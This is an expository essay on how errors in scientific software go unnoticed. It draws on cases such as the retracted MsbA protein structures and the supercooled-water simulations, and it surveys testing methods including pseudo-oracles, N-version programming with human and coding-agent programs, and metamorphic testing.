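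Much of what people recognise in a plot comes from the data and the equations, and almost any method will reproduce it. A streamflow model driven by measured rainfall will show a peak after each storm because the storms are in the input. A simulated spring will swing back and forth because its equation makes it do so. These features are good evidence that the program is solving roughly the right kind of problem, but they don't show that it is solving it accurately.

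Creswell and colleagues tested this with a damped spring under a force that reverses direction halfway through. They generated artificial data with an accurate solver and added noise. Then they solved the equation less and less accurately and plotted the motion each time. The curves hardly changed, but the log-likelihood, which measures how well a given spring stiffness explains the data, changed drastically. Scientists use the log-likelihood to estimate the stiffness.

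Suppose the computed position is off by 0.01 at each of 75 data points, on a curve that rises above 1. On a plot, that error would be about as wide as the line. If the measurement noise is also 0.01, the error lowers the log-likelihood by 37.5 on average, so the correct stiffness looks about 10¹⁶ times less likely than it should. With noise of 0.1, the drop is less than 0.4. An error too small to see may therefore be harmless in a study with noisy data but ruin the conclusions of one with less noise.

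### A stable answer that is wrong

Users often trust a calculation more once its output has stopped changing. A sequence that J.-M. Muller presented in 1989 shows why this can be a mistake. It starts with x₀ = 11/2 and x₁ = 61/11, and each further term follows from the last two:

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − (1130 − 3000/xₙ₋₁)/xₙ

The sequence approaches 6 in exact arithmetic, but Rump, a mathematician at Hamburg University of Technology, notes that it converges to 100 in ordinary double precision.

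*Numerical examples*, part of the documentation for CADNA, a tool that estimates round-off error, lists the computed terms. They rise steadily to about 5.90, as they should, then drop to 5.65, 0.97 and −507, jump to 107, and settle at 100. Someone who looked at the whole list would see that something had gone wrong, but printing only the final value would show just 100, and running the program for longer would give 100 again.

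The error arises because a computer cannot store 61/11 exactly, so it starts from a number that differs in about the sixteenth digit. The sequence can stay constant at 5, 6 or 100, but only very special starting numbers lead to 6. Almost all others lead to 100. Each step makes the difference about 17 times larger, so after a dozen or so steps it has grown from the sixteenth digit to the first.

Substituting the answer back into the formula doesn't reveal the error either, because 111 − (1130 − 3000/100)/100 is exactly 100. The computer has again solved a nearby problem, one with a very slightly different starting value. In the decay problem, a 5 per cent change in the rate changed the answer by 5 per cent, but this problem is so sensitive that a tiny change in the starting value gives a completely different solution. Muller built the example to make a point, and most scientific calculations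 are far less sensitive, but it does prove that a steady output can be wrong.

### Crude methods that fail visibly

Many crude methods produce output that is obviously wrong. For example, if the time step in the upwind scheme is so long that the water crosses more than one cell per step, ν exceeds 1 and D becomes negative. Negative diffusion sharpens every small bump instead of smoothing it, and the solution grows exponentially.

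Another scheme fails in the same way at any step size, although it seems like an improvement on the upwind method. It estimates the slope from the neighbours on both sides of a cell instead of the upstream neighbour alone. With Euler steps, its modified equation has a diffusion coefficient of −a²Δt/2, which is −0.0025 in the pulse example. This is the same size as the upwind error but with the opposite sign. By t = 1 the pulse has broken up into oscillations dozens of times higher than the original peak, with large negative concentrations between them.

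*High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014), a set of lecture notes, explains that the upwind scheme is the two-sided scheme plus a diffusion term, which makes it stable. If a programmer sees the oscillations and switches to upwind, the output in the pulse example becomes smooth and positive, but the error in the diffusion is as large as before.

More accurate methods can also look worse than crude ones. The Lax–Wendroff method has second-order accuracy, but when a concentration drops suddenly from 1 to 0, its first step with ν = 0.5 produces a value of 1.125 just behind the drop. The upwind method never goes outside the range from 0 to 1, so a user who compared the two plots could easily keep the wrong one.

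Creswell and colleagues found something similar in their spring model. They compared Euler's method with a more advanced solver that adjusts its step size, set loosely enough that both made the same error in the log-likelihood at the true stiffness. Across a range of stiffnesses, Euler's method gave a smooth log-likelihood curve with a single peak in slightly the wrong place, while the advanced solver gave a jagged curve with false peaks. In further tests with low noise, false peaks like these trapped the fitting algorithm, so runs from different starting points disagreed, which at least warns the user. With Euler's method, the wrong stiffness would have looked well determined. Johnston, Baker and Simpson (2024), in *Efficient inference for differential equation models without numerical solvers*, describe the effects of such errors as "sometimes hidden" and avoid them by fitting models without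 solving the equations.

The errors left in finished software are probably not a fair sample of the errors programmers make. People repair a program that crashes, oscillates or prints negative concentrations, and they tend to stop when the output looks right. Suppose a program begins with 20 numerical errors, 15 visible and 5 silent, and its programmers fix 14 of the visible ones and 1 of the silent ones. Four of the five remaining errors are silent. The share of silent errors has risen from a quarter to four fifths, even though the program is much better.

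These numbers are invented, and the argument is reasoning rather than a measured result. The strength of the effect depends on what people look for. A team that repeats its calculations on finer grids can also catch some silent errors, and a team in a hurry may leave visible ones unfixed. The effect should be strongest when someone revises a program until its output looks plausible and checks nothing else.

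## How long have wrong results gone unnoticed, and why?

Errors are hard to notice in a single program when its output looks right, but they should show up when several independent programs do the same job. Seismic data processing offered a rare chance to compare such programs. Oil companies search for places to drill by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes, and the raw recordings usually contain at least as much noise as signal. Software cleans them up in about thirty steps, each working on the output of the one before. The companies that wrote this software were rivals, so they had developed it separately, often from the same published mathematics.

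### Nine programs and one set of data

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Hatton and Roberts compared how nine of these commercial packages processed the same recordings. Hatton describes the design in *The T-Experiments* (1997). A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every user setting. Fourteen steps used published algorithms, and Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' outputs after each one. Another 20 steps branched off from the main sequence and used the companies' own variants.

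The first step only read the data from tape and converted them to each machine's number format. After it the packages agreed to about 0.001 per cent, which is as close as single-precision arithmetic allows. By the fourth comparison the spread was about 8 per cent. By the fourteenth, where a geologist would start to interpret the picture, it was around 100 per cent. Hatton compares this with other sources of disagreement:

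| What differs between the runs | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| Only the rounding of single-precision numbers | 6 |
| The computer and compiler, with the same package | 4 |
| The version of one package, as its developers keep changing it | 1–2 |
| The package, with the same data and algorithms | 1 |

Geologists needed two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions. Differences of about 5 per cent are visible to the eye in this kind of data, so anyone who put the final pictures side by side would have seen the differences. But a user with one package saw only one picture, which looked fine. Experienced geoscientists who examined the nine versions of the picture thought they were different but equally legitimate views of the rock. Hatton remarks that the choice between them could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

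Hatton blames software faults for the differences. Hardware and compilers can't be the main cause, because one package's results still agreed to four significant figures after it was moved to another machine. Many of the recordings were also shifted by one or two time samples, as happens when a loop starts or stops one place too early or too late. Hatton corrected for these shifts before he measured the differences, so the figures above exclude them. Several times, he and Roberts reported an obvious discrepancy to the developers. Each time, the developers found a fault that had been in the package for some time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

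So faults caused some of the disagreement, but it is hard to say how much, because Hatton and Roberts followed up only a few discrepancies, and two programmers can implement the same published formula with different numerical choices. On the branches, where the companies' methods differed, the spread was two to seven times as wide. The study measured disagreement rather than error, since nobody knew the right picture. Dropping one bad package would not have reduced the disagreement much, because different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. The average difference grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the original abstract, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). A typical step took about 5,000 lines, so each one added a little over 1 per cent.

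In a companion experiment, Hatton examined code without running it. He automatically searched 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages, all in regular use and drawn from many fields, for constructions that are likely to fail, such as reading a variable that was never set. The Fortran code had about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. For C, his conclusions give about 8, but the figures in his table work out to about 5. Many such faults never affect a result, so the count alone is a poor measure of accuracy. The seismic software had a lower fault rate than average, yet its outputs agreed to only one significant figure.

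Disagreements of this size have also appeared since the 1990s. Ships map the seabed by measuring how strongly it reflects sound. In *Results from the first phase of the seafloor backscatter processing software inter-comparison*, Malik, Schimel and colleagues (2019) report that different software packages, given the same data, often produce maps that differ by more than 5 decibels. A difference of 5 decibels is a factor of about three in intensity.

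### Where independent programs do agree

Physicists and chemists got a much better result with density-functional theory, which calculates a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 programs, in 40 configurations, on crystals of 71 elements. Each program calculated how a crystal's energy changes as it is squeezed or stretched. The recent programs differed from each other about as little as high-precision experiments do, while older methods agreed less well.

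A follow-up study in 2024 extended the comparison to 96 elements with ten crystal structures each, for a total of 960 curves. Two programs that treat every electron explicitly each calculated all the curves independently, and their results served as the reference. The researchers then used these curves to check nine faster approaches that replace the inner electrons with a simplified model, and improved those approaches in places.

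The results were easier to compare than those of seismic processing. A perfect crystal has no noise, and everyone used the same approximation for the interactions between electrons, so every program was meant to compute the same well-defined number. A single measure, the typical gap between two energy curves, then showed at once which program disagreed with the others and for which element. The participants also published their results, so developers could find the outliers and fix them. The seismic companies had kept their code secret from one another, and a developer could not know that a rival's program gave a different picture.

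Agreement of this kind is verification, not validation, because all the programs used the same approximation for the electrons. If that approximation is poor for some material, they will all be wrong. The comparison also covers only simple crystals, so it is weaker evidence about complicated ones.

### The mirror-image proteins

In most of science nobody runs nine programs on the same data, and an error may be discovered only when someone else gets conflicting results. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE, which carry substances across bacterial membranes. The structures were wrong because a small program the group used to prepare its data had a reversed sign.

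To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and record how strongly it scatters them in each direction. They also need the phases of the scattered waves, which the detector doesn't record. They can recover the phases by adding heavy atoms to the crystal, which create slight differences between reflections in opposite directions. The program swapped the two reflections in each pair while converting the data between formats, so every difference had the wrong sign.

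Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, made the same mistake on purpose, with good data from two other proteins. The data always allow two arrangements of the heavy atoms, one the mirror image of the other. Normally, only the right arrangement gives a readable map of the protein, so the crystallographer can tell them apart. With the signs reversed, the wrong arrangement gave the readable map, a mirror image of the true one. The statistics crystallographers use to judge such a map were almost the same as for the correct data.

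The helices in proteins twist to the right, so in a mirror-image map they twist to the left. Jeffrey writes that this would be difficult to miss at high resolution. But the first MsbA study had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), at which the direction of the twist is very hard to make out.

When Chang's group built an ordinary protein model into the reversed map, the model fitted badly. Its free R factor, a standard measure of misfit on data held back from the fitting, was high enough to justify suspicion. The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. This lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points, to a value not unusual for such a resolution. The additional freedom absorbed part of the error, much as the fitted diffusivity did in the river example. Jeffrey thinks the group paid more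 attention to getting the free R factor into the publishable range than to how well the model matched the map.

Some people had doubts. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that biochemical evidence on related proteins had pointed to a different arrangement. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody else had an image of the whole protein to compare with. Chang said that he didn't question the software at the time.

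In the meantime, the wrong structures served as a standard for judging other people's work. The Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that a number of scientists had been unable to publish results because they seemed to contradict the structures. He also knew of a researcher who had lost a grant for the same reason. The error lasted five years from the first paper, until Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a more detailed structure of a related protein in September 2006 that was plainly incompatible with Chang's. By then, other papers had cited Chang's five papers about 700 times.

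### One basin or two

In the protein case, the doubters had no calculation of their own to compare with the published one. Two groups that simulated supercooled water each had their own calculation, but they still took five years to find out why their results disagreed.

Very pure water can stay liquid far below its freezing point. One theory is that at low enough temperatures it has two distinct liquid forms, one denser than the other. This is hard to test experimentally because the water freezes almost at once, so theorists used simulations to calculate the free energy of water at different densities. Each liquid form should appear as a basin in the resulting landscape. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins. In 2011 David Chandler and David Limmer at Berkeley found only one. Both groups used the same model of the water molecule, ST2, so they should have obtained the same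 landscape.

According to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018), the Berkeley result seemed unremarkable to most people who heard it, since it meant that deeply supercooled water looked much like ordinary water. Chandler also had a formidable reputation, and he and Limmer had a physical explanation for the discrepancy, which they gave in the title of their paper, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011). They thought the second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. Chandler told Physics World that the density fluctuates many times while the crystal slowly takes shape, and that others had mistaken those fluctuations for changes between two liquids.

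The explanation was reasonable, so the Princeton group went back to its own program. Jeremy Palmer, who joined to speed up the code, made it three or four times faster, so the simulations could run longer. The group repeated the calculation by half a dozen methods and kept finding two liquids.

The fault was in a shortcut that made the Berkeley program fast. The program generated new arrangements of the molecules by letting them move for short bursts, and it set their starting velocities by picking pairs of molecules and swapping the velocities of their atoms. This made the molecules behave as if they were tens of degrees hotter than the user had set. At that temperature the two liquids merge into one, so a single basin was roughly the right answer for warmer water. The crude methods in the previous section also solved a problem close to the intended one.

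To show this, the Princeton group needed the Berkeley code, which it requested in late 2013 but didn't get. Limmer says he was willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were freely available on request, and the Princeton group received a working version after more emails and an appeal to the journal's editors. Palmer needed about a week to pick out three or four suspicious places, and the team spent a few months testing them. When the team replaced the velocity swap with a standard procedure, the two groups' results agreed.

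The Princeton group's paper came out in 2018, seven years after the dispute began. A conference talk, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), reports that three consistency checks from statistical mechanics easily detect the flaw. For example, the molecules' rotation and their movement from place to place corresponded to different temperatures, which cannot happen in equilibrium, so researchers could detect the flaw without knowing how many liquids there were.

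Limmer has continued to defend the work, arguing that a simulation doesn't in principle have to set velocities in one particular way. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the molecules were too hot, and other groups have since confirmed the Princeton calculations. Palmer's main complaint was that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley procedure from the published paper, because the paper didn't describe what the program actually did.

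### The order of the files

The Willoughby–Hoye scripts, published in 2014, help chemists work out a molecule's structure. They calculate its chemical shifts, the positions of the peaks it should produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. If the calculated shifts match the measured ones, the proposed structure is probably right.

In 2019 a team at the University of Hawai'i noticed that a set of Python scripts gave different answers on different computers. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* lists the results for one test. Windows 10 and an older version of macOS gave the correct answer, 173.2, while a newer macOS gave 172.7 and Ubuntu Linux gave 172.4. The scripts relied on the order in which the operating system listed files, which can differ between systems.

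Suppose a molecule switches between three shapes, spending 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its time in them, and the shapes have shifts of 50, 52 and 55. The correct weighted average is 50.9. A script that reads the first two files in the wrong order swaps their weights and prints 51.9. Any such mix-up still produces a weighted average of the same three numbers, so the result always falls between 50 and 55 and looks believable.

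The fault went unnoticed for five years, until someone ran the same calculation on two systems. Repeating a calculation on the same machine is a common check, but it could not reveal this fault because a chemist who always worked on one computer would get the same wrong answer every time.

The error's effect on the literature is unknown. Chemistry World reports more than 150 citations of the scripts but notes that some of the citing papers probably didn't use them. Others will have run the scripts on a system that gave correct results, and ChemistryViews adds that authors seldom state their operating system. The figure of 150 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of wrong papers than an estimate of it.

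### Clouds on Mars

In the three cases above, outsiders found the fault or supplied the result that exposed it. But developers at NASA's Ames Research Center found a fault in their own model of the Martian climate, after they had published a long paper describing the model and comparing it with observations.

In that paper, *Documentation of the NASA/Ames Legacy Mars Global Climate Model* (2019), Haberle, Kahre and colleagues were unusually careful. They avoided adjusting the water cycle to fit the data, and described "virtually no tuning". The model still reproduced the seasonal changes in water vapour, the temperatures, and the thickness of a belt of cloud that forms when Mars is far from the Sun. The team had high confidence in their algorithms but added that no model is free of bugs. The model's main weakness was that its water cycle was too dry, which they attributed to weak vertical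 mixing in the atmosphere.

*Correcting a Radiation Code Error* (2021) reports that the team later found a coding error that had roughly halved the clouds' infrared opacity, which determines how strongly they absorb and emit heat. When the team corrected the error, the model became too wet and too cloudy. To compensate, they lowered a parameter that controls how easily cloud particles form from 0.975 to 0.965. The new version had a similar water vapour cycle and temperatures to the old one, but the clouds in the belt were only about half as thick.

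The two versions probably agree on temperature because one has twice as much cloud, but each part of it is half as effective, so the total effect on heat is about the same. If so, comparing the model with observed temperatures was unlikely to reveal the error. The model's dryness was a better clue. The error contributed to it, since correcting the code made the model wetter, but Haberle and colleagues had a plausible physical explanation for the dryness and investigated that first.

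The correction came less than three years after the paper. This case is also the mildest of the four because many of the original results still hold, although they now depend on a different value of a parameter that nobody knows precisely.

### How scientists judge their output

Chang's trust in the software was not unusual. Kanewala and Bieman cite four studies that found that scientists see the code and the model it implements as one thing. One of these is Rebecca Sanders and Diane Kelly's set of interviews with scientists who write or use such programs. Scientists run the program to test the theory, not to look for faults in the code. They count output that matches their expectations as support for both, and if it doesn't match, they may suspect the theory first.

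Steve Easterbrook and Timothy Johns observed that climate scientists at the UK's Met Office treated a change to the model much like an experiment. The scientists predicted the change's effect, ran the model with and without it, and compared the two runs. This is a more disciplined check than glancing at a plot, but like regression testing, it works best for errors that a change introduces.

*Software Testing in a Scientific Research Group* (Patrick, Elderfield and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 12 members of a Cambridge group that models the spread of disease and advises governments. All 12 tested their programs by running them and checking whether the output seemed correct. Half had heard of automated unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, but no more than three used them. Nobody measured how much of the code their tests ran. Ten said they used assertions, which stop a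 program when some condition fails, but interviews showed that most meant something weaker, such as a warning printed on the screen that a user could easily miss.

Still, group members had grounds for their judgement. They reproduced published results before adding anything new, or shrank a map to a single square so that a simpler model could predict the answer. They knew that a disease should spread if each case infects more than one other person, and die out if it infects fewer. They also expected that letting spores travel further would scatter the disease more widely. These are sound partial oracles and metamorphic relations, even if the scientists did not call them that. Patrick and colleagues believe that scientists are good at spotting results that seem wrong, but they surveyed scientists about their practices and did not test how often the scientists succeed.

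### Do people check only the results that surprise them?

If scientists judge output by what they expect, they probably investigate surprising results and accept the rest. Errors that push a result towards the expected answer would then go unnoticed for longer than errors that push it away. This argument is persuasive and fits what is known about scientists' habits, but the evidence for it is indirect.

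The four cases only partly support the idea that wrong results go unnoticed because they match what people expect. Chandler and Limmer found a single liquid natural and accepted it, while Debenedetti found it astonishing and set out to explain it. The NMR scripts came under suspicion when two computers gave different results. Chang's structures surprised people who knew the biochemistry but lasted for five years, because the doubters had no access to the program and no data of their own that could settle the matter. The Martian model was visibly too dry, and its developers discussed the problem at length without finding the fault.

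When a result surprises people, they seem to look for an explanation, but not necessarily in the code. Chang's group attributed a bad fit to disorder in the crystal, Haberle's team attributed dryness to weak mixing, and Chandler attributed a rival's result to slow freezing. Each explanation was good physics or chemistry, and an expert can nearly always think of one. The scientists mentioned earlier also changed their physics before finding a small fault in the code. Expertise therefore helps people notice that a result is odd, but it also helps them find reasons to keep it.

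To test whether scientists are more likely to miss errors that fit their expectations, researchers would need to plant faults in the scientists' programs, some moving the output towards what they expect and others moving it away by the same amount, and count how many of each kind the scientists find. None of the studies above did this. Until someone does, the claim is a reasonable guess, supported by a few stories that people remember partly because they illustrate it.

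### The case for expert judgement

Not everyone thinks scientific software is in a bad state. In 2012, Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook used bug reports and developers' change notes to count the defects in three leading climate models. They found very few defects per thousand lines compared with well-known open-source programs of similar size.

Climate modellers also have advantages that Chang lacked. Many people use the same model every day, several institutions build their own, and all compare their results with observations. On this view, an error large enough to matter will eventually produce a result that looks wrong to someone who knows what to expect, and an error that never does is probably harmless. The Martian model gives this some support, since a factor-of-two error in one quantity left the temperatures much the same.

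The low defect counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they include only defects that somebody noticed and recorded. If two programs each contain 100 faults, and users find 60 in the first and 10 in the second, the second will appear six times as good. Kanewala and Bieman, citing this study among others, point out that scientists regularly use only a limited part of a program, so the rest may contain unacknowledged errors.

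Hatton's count has the opposite weakness, because it includes constructions that might fail, whether or not they ever do. A climate model could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other, and neither shows how far the model's output is from the truth.

The claim that undetected errors are harmless holds for the quantities that scientists compare with observations, but a model is usually most valuable for the quantities they can't observe. The Mars team could check temperatures against measurements from orbit, but someone who took the cloud thickness from the 2019 simulation for another purpose would have had a value about twice what the corrected model now gives.

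Still, expert judgement played a part in nearly every discovery. Higgins distrusted the protein structures as soon as he saw them, and Debenedetti's group guessed where the Berkeley code was likely to be wrong before testing it. But for years they couldn't prove their suspicions, because Higgins had no independent structure and Debenedetti's group didn't have the source code.

### Why the famous cases give no rate

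These errors were found because the results were important enough to attract rivals or further users, who exposed them. A wrong result in a paper that nobody builds on may never be found. Scientists also catch errors before publication, and these may be far more numerous, but nobody else hears of them. So we can't conclude from the known cases that scientific software is usually wrong, or that errors last about five years.

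The durations are biased in the same way, because short-lived errors are overrepresented among those already found. The faults in the protein structures, the water simulations and the NMR scripts each took about five years to identify, but an error from 2014 that takes thirty years to find can't appear in any list before 2044.

To estimate how often wrong results go unnoticed, researchers would need to choose programs without knowing whether they had faults, then have other people independently write new versions of each one. Hatton and Roberts came closest. They chose their packages because rival versions existed, not because anyone suspected a fault, but all nine came from one industry, and the experiment ended more than thirty years ago.

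## What can be checked when the answer is unknown?

Writing a second version of a program is one of the oldest ways to test software that has no oracle, though it takes a lot of work. Davis and Weyuker proposed this method in 1981. The second version, called a pseudo-oracle, is written independently, and the tester runs both programs on the same input. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding and discretisation can explain, at least one of the programs is wrong.

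Suppose the program for the decaying pollutant has the faulty loop that stops one step early, so it prints 40.63. A pseudo-oracle that also uses Crank–Nicolson with one-hour steps prints 36.76. The tester can tell from the difference that something is wrong, even without the exact answer.

*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reviews 137 papers on techniques such as comparing a program's output with that of a second program written for the same task. It repeats Davis and Weyuker's advice to save effort by writing the second program in whichever language is quickest to write in, since nobody will use it for real work and it can run slowly. When the two programs disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is at fault. A third program can help decide, although two wrong programs sometimes agree and make a correct one look faulty. The study also suggests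 repeating all the tests after each repair, because a mistake that both programs share can hide another fault on the same inputs.

A mistake that both programs share goes unnoticed, but for years many engineers assumed that such mistakes would be rare.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The assumption that separately written programs fail independently mattered for safety as well as for testing. By the 1980s the Airbus A310 had two independently written programs controlling its wing flaps, and Swedish railways used two for their signals. If each program fails in one case in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, both fail in only one case in a million.

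John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss it with one another. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

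Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. Version 20 failed 936 times altogether, so chance alone would have produced less than one joint failure between the two.

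Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosine hardly changes near zero. To six decimal places, the cosine of 0.0005 radians is 1.000000, the same as the cosine of zero.

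About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that compilers and tests may catch unusual slips but miss common misconceptions. They thought the specification was an unlikely cause, because another team had already used it and helped to remove its ambiguities.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had long promoted the use of several versions, and three of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and said that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own project, six teams had written a program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

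In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The UCLA project had not tested for independence. They also pointed to a later NASA-led experiment that one of the critics had worked on. It used 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent.

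The reply gives only one side's account, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss. A stricter process might still produce fewer shared faults, though Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They also limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

Neither side's argument shows that extra versions are useless. The reply gives the average failure rate for groups of three programs that vote, where a group fails if at least two of its programs fail. The table's prediction for independent failures comes from the failure counts of the 27 programs.

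| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | About 700 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Three programs voting, as observed | About 40 |

Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, which is a real gain, but independence would have made them several hundred times rarer.

A tester who compares two programs is in a somewhat better position than an engineer who relies on a vote, because joint failures mislead the tester only if both programs give the same wrong output. Two programs that get a yes-or-no launch decision wrong must agree, but a concentration can be wrong in many ways, so two unrelated mistakes will seldom produce the same number. Faults in the seismic packages therefore showed up as disagreement. A pseudo-oracle is weakest when both programmers have misunderstood something in the same way.

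### The experiment with coding agents

Writing a second version of a program used to take as much work as writing the first, but a coding agent can now do it in minutes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using its original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Among the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests.

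Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The rest tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different tools did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three points. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the larger circle gives the wrong answer.

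Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of all possible groups, 68 per cent never failed. The rest failed largely because so many programs contained the same error. The agents worked from one specification, and their models had probably learned from much of the same text. Agreement between two agents' programs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least on the parts of a problem where a plausible formula is wrong.

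### Relations between runs

Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen proposed in the late 1990s, needs only one program, but the tester has to run it at least twice. The tester may not know the correct output for any input, but may know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, give a formal definition. Suppose a program is meant to compute a function f, which takes inputs from a set X to outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation R is a property that f must have for a group of n inputs and their outputs, where n is at least 2:

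R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ

The tester freely chooses some of the inputs, called source inputs, and uses the relation to construct the others, called follow-up inputs. The tester then runs the program on all of them and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. If they don't, the program is faulty.

For the sine function, one relation is sin(x) = sin(π − x). Here n is 2, the source input is any x, the follow-up input is π − x, and the outputs must be equal. Suppose a program calculates the sine from the first three terms of its series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. At x = 1 it prints 0.8417, which looks right, but at π − 1 it prints 0.8800. Because the outputs differ, the tester can reject the program without looking up the correct value of either sine.

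Another true relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would not catch this mistake. The three-term formula contains only odd powers of x, so changing the sign of the input always changes the sign of the output. A program that returned twice the sine would satisfy both relations.

Symmetries in the physics often determine how a scientific program's output should respond to a change in its input. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2021) uses a small program that calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface. The program calculates the water's speed from the slope of the sea surface, then averages the energy over a grid. The grid wraps around, so the last column is next to the first. Shifting all the data by one column therefore makes no physical difference and should leave the energy unchanged.

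One of the two versions of the program was faulty because it ignored the wrap-around. It still passed most of the tests, including those that reversed a direction, swapped the two directions or rescaled the data. It failed only the tests that shifted the data cyclically along either direction.

Suppose the sea-surface heights at four points on a ring are 0, 1, 3 and 2, and the sum of the squared differences between neighbours stands in for the energy. The differences around the ring are 1, 2, −1 and −2, so the right answer is 10. A program that forgets the step from the last point back to the first gets 6. Reversing or shifting the heights around the ring should not change the result. If the tester reverses them, the program gets 6 again and passes. If the tester shifts them to 2, 0, 1, 3, the program leaves out a different step and gets 9, so it fails the test.

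### Finding good relations

In Hiremath and colleagues' example, a tester who stopped after the reversals and rescalings would have missed the fault. Patel and Hierons report that, in experiments, metamorphic testing has detected between 5 and 100 per cent of deliberately planted faults, a share called the mutation score. With a range that wide, an average would be little help in predicting the score for a particular program.

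Some problems offer more relations than others. Researchers found nine for Dijkstra's algorithm, which calculates the shortest route through a network, but only one for a function that statisticians use to convert probabilities into values. One relation is stronger than another if, whenever it holds for every input, the other must too. A stronger relation doesn't necessarily detect faults more often. In an experiment with nine relations and 16 faults, the weakest relation had the highest detection rate for 15 of the faults, and the strongest had the lowest rate for 13. This can happen because testers try only a sample of inputs, and a weaker relation may fail on more of them.

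People disagree about how hard it is to find metamorphic relations. *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?* reports that even inexperienced testers found enough suitable ones after very little training, and that a small, varied set detected faults about as well as an oracle did. But Patel and Hierons cite findings that students did worse on exercises in metamorphic testing than in two standard methods, and that subject experts found more and better relations than other people did. Both sets of results can be true if it is easy to find a few relations but hard to find enough to cover every part of a complicated model.

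Scientists may be well placed to find metamorphic relations because they know the symmetries of their equations. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues suggest in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) that relations found for one ocean model might also hold for others that represent the same physics. They also want to automate the search. Their method looks for changes to the input that leave the output the same and differ from those already found. In the 2021 paper they found several, but suspected that these were combinations of simpler relations and would be hard to explain in physical terms.

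*Empirical Evaluation of Approaches to Testing Applications without Test Oracles* (2010), by Christian Murphy and Gail Kaiser of Columbia University, reports two studies comparing metamorphic testing with its main alternatives. The alternatives included pseudo-oracles and assertions that check a program's internal values while it runs. The lowest figure in Patel and Hierons's range, 5 per cent, comes from an experiment by Murphy's group, so even advocates of metamorphic testing have found programs on which it did badly.

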